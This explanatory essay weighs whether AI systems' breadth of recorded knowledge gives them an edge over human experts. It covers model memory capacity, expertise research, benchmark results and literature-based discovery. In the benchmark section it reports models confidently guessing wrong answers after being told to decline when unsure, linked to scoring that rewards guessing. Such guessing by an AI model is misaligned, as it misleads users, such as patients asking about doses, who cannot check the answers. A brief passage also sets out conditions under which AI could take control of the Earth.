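# Does access to all recorded knowledge give AI systems an advantage over human experts?

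## What is the argument, and what does one need to know to judge it?

A language model is an AI system that learns from text. The largest ones have learned from a large share of what people have put online and from many books. Their training material includes scientific papers, law reports, repair manuals, novels and program code. No person has read nearly as much. A cardiologist who reads every evening for forty years will still have read only a small fraction of the literature on the heart, and hardly anything on bridge design or Byzantine law. Some writers conclude that AI systems have, or will soon have, a general advantage over human experts, and that this advantage will extend from answering questions to science, the economy and public life.

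The argument has five steps, and each one leans on those before it.

1. An AI system holds far more recorded knowledge than any person does. Recorded knowledge means whatever people have written down, or stored in some other form that a machine can read.
2. The system can combine what it holds, so that a result from one field bears on a problem in another.
3. It works faster than people do, and its owners can run many copies of it at once.
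4. Its lead over human experts lasts, or grows.
5. The lead turns into influence over what people believe and what firms and governments decide.

Any of these can fail separately. A system might store a fact but get it wrong when asked. It might state two findings correctly and never connect them. Speed helps little when the work has to wait for a crop to grow. AI systems' lead over human experts can shrink if the experts start using the same systems, or stop growing if there is nothing more to learn from text. Knowledge also doesn't always bring influence, since many very knowledgeable people have none.

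If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has only about a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). But not every conclusion needs the whole chain. The first three steps may be enough for AI to speed up science, and a company could gain a good deal of influence from a lead that lasts only a couple of years.

### How a language model stores and uses what it learned

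A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start at random values. Big models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next "token", which may be only a piece of a word). The program compares these probabilities with the word that really came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. After trillions of such corrections, the model predicts text well. This requires knowledge. A model that reliably completes "The capital of Mongolia is" must have stored something about Mongolia. That knowledge is spread across the parameters rather than listed in a table of facts.

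The usual score for this kind of prediction is perplexity. If a model gave the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ ).

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean the model predicted every word correctly with complete certainty.

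A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, because the most likely text after a question is often another question. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result.

A human expert keeps learning from each case, whereas an AI model's parameters stay fixed after its developer finishes training it. The model can use text that the user or a search tool supplies during a conversation, but that text doesn't change its parameters. A physicist who wrote in to Noahpinion, the blog of the economics writer Noah Smith, described today's systems as "trapped like a fly in cognitive amber" and blamed catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training data to overwrite what a network learned earlier. Developers work around the problem with stored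 notes, search and frequent new models.

An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps. Software around the model gives it a goal, runs each action it proposes (such as a search or a piece of code), returns the result and requests the next action, until the task is complete or the budget runs out. An agent can therefore look up information that isn't stored in its parameters. Because a model is a file of numbers, its owner can also run many copies at once, all starting with the same knowledge.

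### What makes someone an expert

Psychologists who study experts describe expertise as something other than a stock of facts, so access to all recorded knowledge does not settle the argument. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master could put back most of the pieces if the position came from a real game, but did hardly better than a beginner if the pieces were scattered at random. The master had a special memory for the patterns that real games produce, not for chess pieces in general.

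K. Anders Ericsson, who spent his career studying how people acquire such skill, attributed it mainly to deliberate practice, meaning long hours on tasks slightly beyond one's present ability, with quick feedback about mistakes. Psychologists still dispute how much of the difference in skill between people this explains. Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that they seldom compared options. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of an action that usually works on that kind, imagined carrying it out, and gave the order if he saw no problem. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist much more sceptical of expert intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only when the field is regular enough for patterns to exist and the expert has had enough practice with feedback to learn them.

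Expertise in this sense is the ability, gained through practice and feedback, to judge and act well in a particular field. AI's advantage over human experts is therefore smaller than the number of books it has read would suggest. But this does not necessarily give people the advantage, because training a model is also practice with feedback, equivalent to many lifetimes of it. How much that practice helps depends on what the feedback was about. In mathematics or programming, a model can attempt the real task and a computer can mark the attempt. With fires, the model has mostly practised predicting what people wrote about them. In some other fields, such as long-range political forecasting, Klein and Kahneman's conditions do not hold, so human experts may have little skill for a machine to beat.

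### Where the idea comes from

The idea that machines might outdo people at every intellectual task is much older than language models. The British statistician Irving John Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In the excerpts reproduced on the website organism.earth, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century, but it didn't. His argument depended on the machine's skill at design and hardly at all on how much it had read.

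In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the now usual definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area. He counted social skills and general wisdom among those areas, as well as creativity in science. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave more weight to memory and knowledge. It listed ten advantages of digital minds, including storage, copying and the sharing of memories, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks used to build language models, left Google and began to warn the public about AI, partly because identical copies of a model can pool what each has learned.

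### The claim in 2026

Unlike Good and Bostrom, who wrote about machines that did not exist, Noah Smith writes about the ones people use now. In a 2026 essay that Asia Times republished, he argued that superintelligence is already here, so there is no point in debating when it will arrive.

Smith suggests that a century ago most people would have counted quick calculation and a large memory as part of intelligence. Once computers became far better than people at both, people began to reserve the word for what machines still could not do, such as recognising patterns or holding a conversation. Computers were already contributing to research, though. In the 1970s mathematicians used one to check a very large number of cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Computers still lacked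 language and concepts, which language models added at roughly the human level while keeping the superhuman memory and speed. Smith argues that this combination lets a machine do things that no person can, such as go through an entire scientific literature in a few minutes or be expert in every complex subject at once.

Smith does not claim that machines beat people at everything, and he doubts that they need to. He notes that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, yet humans took over the planet. He also thinks people may already be close to the limit in judgement and intuition, so that AI will never get far past them there. Smith says the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but would sound like "a fairly smart normal dude" if asked where to get lunch.

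This claim is partly a finding about AI and partly a choice about what "superintelligence" means. One of Smith's readers at Noahpinion objected that the term doesn't usually mean an uneven intelligence that is well below people at many common-sense tasks. The reader is right by Bostrom's definition, which includes general wisdom and social skills. The same reader suspected that the usual notion is also flawed, because it assumes that a machine able to solve one class of hard problems could solve them all. Another reader asked the physicist who had praised AI as a research partner why, if the AI was superintelligent, the physicist was still working on the project. Still, what Smith describes could matter a great deal whatever it is called. A system with ordinary judgement and an exceptionally wide reach across the literature would be new, and most of the argument about knowledge requires only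 that.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made a blunter comparison at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. He said that at the start of the year AI was mostly not as smart as the smartest scientists and that "now it's mostly smarter than them", according to The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026). He added that AI could now do many parts of white-collar jobs. In the quoted remarks, he gave no measure of "smarter". OpenAI also announced partnerships with an Emirati technology group and the state oil company at the event, so he had a commercial interest in the claim.

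Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, took Altman's claim as marketing, and recalled that people had mocked OpenAI for saying that GPT-5, its 2025 model, had "PhD-levels" of intelligence. But he conceded that this older boast had "sort of" come true in 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 1 December, Altman went further and predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

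A day before that prediction, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. They did not say where the first limit should be. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they would track progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts recorded text. Supporters and critics of the argument disagree in large part about whether a better score brings better judgement at a bedside or in a negotiation, so choosing this measure favours one side, perhaps unintentionally.

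### The main objections

Critics reply that much of what experts know is unwritten. In a later post on Noahpinion, Smith himself gives the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines using countless small tricks. These tricks differ from one employee to the next, and nobody has ever written them down in full.

Others stress that the world is hard to predict, no matter how much one has read. Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, because chance limits how accurate such forecasts can be and people are already near that limit.

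The remaining objection is that knowledge alone does not confer power. In his essay declaring that superintelligence was already here, Smith thought AI could take control of the Earth only if it also had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated chain for producing more AI. In his later Zeiss post, he was more certain than ever that machines had become smarter than people, but he observed that people were still driving to work, sitting in front of a computer and collecting a paycheck.

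## How much of the written record does a model hold, and how reliably?

Most critics accept the first step of the argument, that an AI system holds far more recorded knowledge than any person does. None of these objections is directed at that step. But a system may store a fact in its parameters or only be able to look it up, and these are different advantages with different weaknesses.

### Memory and access

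Each time a sentence such as "The Teton Dam collapsed on 5 June 1976" appears in training, it changes the model's parameters only slightly, and updates from other sentences partly undo that change. The model therefore usually retains little from a single appearance, but it retains a fact that the training text keeps repeating. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimates that one pass through a large web crawl might show a model the capital of the United States a million times.

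A model doesn't need such repetition when it looks something up or reads a document the user supplies. One clear mention is enough, even on a page that is an hour old. But the model can read only a limited amount at once. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon takes a million tokens at a time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). That is roughly 750,000 words, or a short shelf of books.

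Human experts have search engines too, so access gives AI systems an edge mainly in speed. No person can match a model's memory. Memory also makes access more useful, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience*, because a model that does not recognise an acronym will search for the wrong thing, and one that is wrongly confident may not search at all. Even so, Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that models do substantially better with search than from memory.

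### How much fits in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many bits of fact a model can store, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They needed facts that no model could have seen before or worked out, so they invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. They used a program to turn these details into short English biographies, with varied wording and sentence order, and trained models only on those biographies.

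The random choices make the information easy to count. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns, so one person comes to

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits,

leaving the name aside. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the test, gives the same number. Allen-Zhu and Li then worked out, from how well each trained model predicted the details, the least information it must have stored, and divided by the number of parameters. The answer came out near 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and designs. At that rate a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of about four million invented people.

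The figure requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, it drops to 1 bit per parameter. Junk text can reduce capacity more. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times shrank by a factor of 20, though with 1,000 exposures it shrank by a factor of only 1.3. Developers also often store a finished model's parameters less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Storing each parameter in 8 binary digits lost no knowledge, but using 4 left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Such losses can be hard to notice in a model's writing. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small models, after drastic compression, still write rare words that they can no longer define.

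In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) arrived at a higher number, between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. No string helped predict another, so a model could improve its predictions only by memorizing. The researchers kept adding strings until the total amount memorized stopped rising, and took that maximum as the model's capacity. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 binary digits raised it only to about 3.8 bits per parameter.

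The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model needs only the beginning of a random string to continue it. To predict an invented person's employer, it must connect the name with a value that might appear anywhere in the paragraph and in many wordings, and it must also use some parameters to model the English. I expect the harder task to reduce the number of bits stored per parameter, although neither study tested this explanation directly. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) had models memorize random labels and found a still lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter. The figure therefore depends on the task, and 2 bits is a fair middle value for facts. Morris and colleagues also measured their plateau on models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with a trillion means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000.

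### The comparison with human memory

A model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits, at 2 bits per parameter. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a passage reproduced by AI Impacts, gives one estimate of an adult's long-term memory as about a billion bits. By these figures, the model could hold about 2,000 times as much.

That estimate comes from Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains how he reached it. Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, then took sensitive memory tests minutes or days later. He subtracted what a person could have guessed without seeing the material and divided the rest by the time spent learning. The rate was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Sixteen waking hours a day at that rate for 70 years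 gives about 3 billion bits, so the ratio could as easily be 700 as 2,000. Merkle thinks the estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten.

The larger problem is that the comparison sets a model's capacity under ideal training, two bits per parameter, against Landauer's measurement of what people had retained. Landauer made this distinction in the title of his 1988 follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. People may well have the greater capacity. Estimates of the number of synapses in the brain run from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion, which at one bit per synapse would be 5 to 500 times the capacity of the trillion-parameter model. Merkle distrusts such figures because the brain is highly redundant and nobody knows how many synapses contribute to memory.

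Landauer also did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. This omission matters more to the argument about experts than any error in the arithmetic, since much of what a surgeon or a fire commander has learned is some kind of skill. A large store is also not impressive by itself. Bostrom remarks that a cheap smartphone holds a couple of orders of magnitude more than Landauer's billion bits. Unlike a phone's memory chip, a language model can use a stored fact to answer a question in new words. It probably holds hundreds or thousands of times as many facts of that kind as any one person, and it would still hold more if the estimate for either were off by a factor of ten.

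### Reading everything and keeping some of it

The gap between models and people is wider in reading than in memory. Developers of the leading models rarely publish the size of their training sets, but Morris and colleagues cite an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, one of Meta's Llama 3 family, that was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. A person who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute reads about 650 million words in 60 years, or nearly 900 million tokens. Reading Llama's training text would take about 17,000 such lifetimes. At 16 hours a day for 80 years, it would still take about 1,600 lifetimes.

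The model can have kept very little of this text word for word. Eight billion parameters at 2 bits each come to 16 billion bits, or one bit for every 940 tokens. Even a trillion parameters would provide only one bit for every seven or eight tokens. The model therefore has to compress. Morris and colleagues observed this when they switched from random strings to real text. Their models memorized individual passages until they ran out of room, then memorized less of each passage and got better at predicting text outside their training data, presumably because rules that cover many passages take less space than the passages themselves.

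Compression loses less than one might think, because most text carries little new information. Allen-Zhu and Li believe, but have not measured, that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together run to about 20 billion words and contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all of it. Their estimate looks reasonable, since it works out to about 0.7 bits per word, compared with about 0.9 for a sample biography from their own test that contains only facts. A large model can hold the equivalent of a very good reference library, but it has to search to reach the full record, down to the supplementary tables of every paper.

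### Rare facts

The facts missing from a model are mostly those that few people wrote about. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models with 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, all on facts that nobody could deduce, such as the year a minor museum opened. Li calibrated the test on 93 models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose with the logarithm of size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added roughly the same number of correct answers. At the obscure end, even the 1.6-trillion-parameter model could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, although most working researchers know dozens of such colleagues.

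Li found that newer models recalled facts no better than older ones of the same size. Reasoning ability per parameter, by contrast, has improved very fast because developers have found more efficient ways to train it. He argues that factual recall per parameter cannot improve much, because a fact such as a founding date cannot be compressed. If he is right, models will remember more obscure facts only as developers build bigger ones, and search will have to supply the rest.

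For years Li has informally tested new models by asking them about Hackergame, a hacking contest at his university in China. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o described the contest correctly but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones. Someone who had never heard of Hackergame would have found the two answers equally convincing.

A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it when a question reverses the order in which the model learned it. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that started from B. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed to name her son. Across a large set of celebrities, it named the parent 79 percent of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33 percent of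 the time when given the parent. Next-word training explains much of this gap, because it strengthens the link from earlier words to later ones but not the reverse. The problem disappeared when the sentence was included in the prompt. Most well-known facts are also unaffected because people have written them down in both orders, so the problem is worst for obscure facts, which models already store badly.

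### Guessing

Gaps in memory would do little harm if models declined to answer instead of guessing. AA-Omniscience, a test by Jackson and colleagues at the firm Artificial Analysis, measures whether they do. The questions cover law, health, business, software, science and the humanities, and each has one short answer that, by design, only an expert in the field would know. The models get no search tool. They are instructed to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test now has 3,000 questions, which the firm keeps private, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

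The firm's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right, so "guess rate" would be a better name. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting in November 2026. In late October, Artificial Analysis gave 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

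A rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of Opus's answers were false. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and from these figures we can estimate the outcomes per 100 questions. The table adds Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest accuracy on the firm's list.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly correct | Guess rate |
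|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Fable recalls the most of the models compared here, but when it doesn't know an answer, it still guesses more than half the time. About one in eight of its answers was wrong, compared with one in 25 for Argon, which declined half the questions. Which model is more useful depends on whether the user can check the answers. A wrong guess does little harm to a lawyer who looks up every citation anyway, but it may seriously harm a patient asking about a dose.

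Models have improved quickly. In the first results, from November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and GPT-5 guessed on 81 percent of the questions it failed to get right. Fable now has a net score of 67, on a set from which the firm has removed the questions that had become too easy. The guess rate hasn't fallen steadily, though. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92 to 51 percent when OpenAI moved to GPT-6 Astra in September, but two months later the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 percent. Jackson and colleagues blame the guessing on the way developers usually test models. They point out that most tests give a point for a correct answer and take nothing off for a wrong one, so guessing can only raise a model's score. If they are right, developers can train models not to guess, and Google seems largely to have done so. The scoreboard lists only models, so it doesn't show how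 often human experts would guess on the same questions. No human could be an expert in all of those fields, but good experts usually know the limits of their own field.

### Faults in the record itself

A model that remembered every published paper perfectly would still repeat the papers' mistakes. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies. Nearly all the originals had reported a statistically significant effect, but little more than a third of the repeats found one.

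Missing papers can mislead as badly as wrong ones. Erick Turner and colleagues showed this in 2008 with 74 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. To someone who read every published article, 48 of 51 trials would have seemed to favour the drugs, whereas the agency judged only about half of all the trials positive. Reading more articles would not have corrected the error, because the missing results were in the agency's unpublished files.

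Other material exists but is hard to get. In 2018 Heather Piwowar and colleagues estimated that at least 28 percent of scholarly articles were free to read, which left most behind a paywall. Google once counted about 130 million distinct books in the world and had scanned about 40 million by 2019. A rich AI company can get more of this material than an individual reader can, because it can buy licences or scan printed books, as Anthropic did with millions of them. But even a rich company can't get laboratory notebooks that other companies won't sell, or knowledge that experts never wrote down.

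These problems matter more because training does not directly give good evidence more weight than bad. It strengthens whatever the text repeats, and famous false findings are repeated often. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models can still learn which sources to favour. When they put a marker in front of the useful passages, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia article, the 20-fold loss from junk text shrank to a factor of two, even though the model was never told what the marker meant. But the model learned which source contained many facts worth storing, which is different from learning which source is right.

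Older models did poorly in direct tests of how well they judge sources. In 2024 Alexander Wan and colleagues gave models web pages that disagreed about a contested question. They found that a model's answer depended largely on how relevant each page was to the question, and little on scientific references or a neutral tone, which people tend to look for. In 2025 Mike Thelwall and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, assess 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had drawn serious criticism, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction. Current agents can look up retraction notices, which that model could not, and they may do much better if asked to check. Human researchers do poorly too. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found in 2021 that studies that failed to replicate are cited more than studies that held up, and that only about 12 percent of the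 papers citing them after the failure mention it.

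## Can a system that has read everything find what no specialist has noticed?

A system that has stored the written record, including its mistakes, may still find things in it that people have missed. Researchers read the journals of their own field and a few neighbouring ones. If half of an answer is in a nutrition journal and the other half in a journal of blood disorders, perhaps nobody has read both.

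### Why specialists miss connections

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that inventors have more to learn as knowledge accumulates. In his model, the amount an inventor has to learn is the breadth of the chosen specialty multiplied by its depth, meaning how much people already know about each part of it. If the depth doubles, an inventor must either learn twice as much or choose a specialty half as broad. Inventors with narrower specialties need colleagues to supply the knowledge they lack.

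Jones looked for these effects in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at first patent also rose, by about eight months per decade. To measure specialization, Jones counted how often a lone inventor's next patent fell in a different technical class, which became about 6 percent less common each decade. The evidence on age is the weakest, because he could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and that quarter was not a random sample.

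Inventor teams were largest in the fields with the most to know. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about 29, so people in the more demanding fields seem to cope by specializing more rather than training longer.

More recent evidence from science supports only part of this account. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) examined nearly 48,000 papers from six fields. Teams grew by about 37 percent between 2010 and 2022, and the typical paper covered a slightly narrower range of topics. But individual scientists had not clearly narrowed their work. The breadth of an established researcher's recent work rose by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could be chance. Papers also cited sources from at least as wide a range of topics as before, so specialists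 are not cut off from other fields.

Researchers may have little professional reason to work outside their specialty, though. Those who had published more in a paper's subfield tended to earn more citations for it, while Nee and colleagues found no clear gain from having worked on a wider range of topics. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that depth helps a researcher's career more reliably than breadth.

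### Undiscovered public knowledge

Don Swanson, a physicist by training who became an information scientist at the University of Chicago, realised in the 1980s that published findings could imply something that nobody knew. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge" and developed a method for finding it, now known as literature-based discovery. His first case was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. The method works like this:

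1. Choose a problem, C. Here C is Raynaud's syndrome.
2. Find a bodily change, B, that researchers have linked to C. Some had reported that Raynaud's patients have abnormally viscous blood.
3. Search other fields for something, A, that affects B. Nutrition researchers had reported that fish oil can make blood less viscous.
4. Check that nobody has already linked A to C. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's and found no citations connecting the two groups.
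5. Propose that A affects C, and ask someone to test it.

Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, to help with the search. It took the titles of all articles on A and on C, listed the words that occurred in both sets, and removed about 5,000 words too common to be useful. A person with a lot of expertise then had to judge the rest. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) reports seven examples and stresses that such a chain of findings doesn't prove that A affects C. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, for instance, or thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing the attacks.

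Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues at Albany Medical College soon tested the fish-oil idea on 32 patients, comparing fish oil with olive oil. According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 to 46.5 minutes in the fish-oil group after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, cold no longer triggered an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

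In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson took an early report of this trial as support for his method. But the trial was tiny, and later evidence did not confirm its result. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) reviewed 20 trials of various treatments, three of them on essential fatty acids such as those in fish oil. It found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements, though most of the trials were too poor to show that fish oil is useless. The founding example of literature-based discovery was therefore still unproven more than 20 years later.

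Swanson's second example has done better. In 1988 he found 11 indirect connections between migraine and a lack of magnesium. More than a dozen research groups then reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took it, and in 2012 the American Academy of Neurology rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine.

### Why most candidate links are false

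A computer can look for such chains far faster than Swanson could, but it will find mostly false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that medicine has 10,000 concepts, such as diseases, drugs and genes. They form

10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 50 million pairs.

Suppose also that 500 of these pairs are real links that nobody has noticed, and that a filter catches 90 percent of the real links while passing only 1 percent of the false ones. It would pass 450 real links and about 500,000 false ones, so only about one candidate in 1,100 would be real. For half of the candidates to be real, the filter could pass no more than about one in 111,000 false links.

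Scientists at the Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin took 45 minutes on average to assess a hypothesis from ten abstracts. At that rate, one person would need nearly 190 working years to assess 500,000 candidate hypotheses. The institute's tool SKiM-GPT uses a language model to do this reading. The institute's *Searching for relevance in a sea of 39 million scientific papers* reports that the tool agreed with the scientists on 13 of 14 hypotheses. This is encouraging, but 14 cases are too few to show whether the tool would accept one in a hundred false links or one in a hundred thousand.

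Several filters in a row can do much better than one. In the example, a second filter as good as the first would raise the share of real links to about one in 13, and a third would raise it to almost nine in ten. But this works only if the filters make their mistakes independently. Filters that rely on the same papers will tend to share mistakes, especially when a well-known finding is false. Because an experiment provides a more independent check, judgment and laboratory work matter as much as reading.

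Researchers can also improve the odds by searching a smaller space. In January 2020 the company BenevolentAI looked among drugs that doctors already knew how to use for ones that might help patients with severe COVID-19. Using a database of relationships drawn from the literature, in two days it narrowed 378 drugs to six, then chose baricitinib, an arthritis drug. US regulators authorized it for emergency use that November, after a trial found that patients who took it recovered faster. The large British trial RECOVERY later found that it reduced deaths by about 13 percent. This is probably the best result literature-based discovery has produced.

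In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues write that the more surprising a hypothesis is, the less likely it is to be true. If dexamethasone helps COVID-19 patients, a similar steroid probably helps too, but no specialist needs a computer to think of that. They count only about 25 specific hypotheses from the field's main groups, and say that biomedical scientists have made limited use of the tools.

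### Patel's question

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why models that had memorized so much had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two things caused the same symptom, and see a possible cure. *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes him. Its author had quipped in 2023 that the models probably had made such discoveries and "we just haven't asked them", but by February 2025 was less sure and reported that Patel had received no good answers.

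In one of several answers published later that year, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that models have nothing like a wandering mind. A person thinking about migraine on the way home may remember something about magnesium, but a model does no work between prompts. Branwen proposed a "day-dreaming loop", in which one program keeps picking pairs of concepts from memory, a model looks for a link between them, and another model rejects dull or implausible links. The system stores the good ideas and combines them further. The loop would be expensive to run because most pairs would yield nothing useful, and it would face the base-rate problem unless the second model was extremely good at judging links.

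Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025) discusses this proposal and adds two possible explanations. Laboratories might not have had time to test the models' best ideas, or the models might lack some part of human creativity. Elicit has a commercial reason to be optimistic because it sells AI tools for searching the literature, but it too concludes that there have been few real discoveries. It uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing way of thinking, and changing that way of thinking so that new ideas become possible. Elicit thinks models could be good at the first two, but it had not yet seen them do anything like inventing calculus.

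One experiment suggests that memory was not the main obstacle. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models summaries of two papers and asked for the main idea of a later paper that had combined them, so the models didn't have to remember the papers or work out which ones belonged together. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real idea. A small open model with 4 billion parameters averaged 4.75, which usually meant that it had the right topic but missed the main idea. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well. When the researchers trained the small model on this task, it scored 34 percent higher than Gemini 3 Pro.

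One weakness of the test is that two papers can inspire many good ideas, but a model gets a low score for any idea except the one that somebody published. Still, the result fits what psychologists say about expertise, since practice with feedback made the models noticeably better at combining ideas and knowing more did not.

### What AI has found since

In 2026 AI systems settled questions that had defeated specialists for decades, including the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. If Patel's question implied that AI makes no discoveries, it is out of date. But Patel asked about connections that someone might notice in passing, and in the best-known cases since Patel asked, people had already posed the question, often long before. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists choosing important questions, rather than merely tractable ones, among the things human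 scientists still do better.

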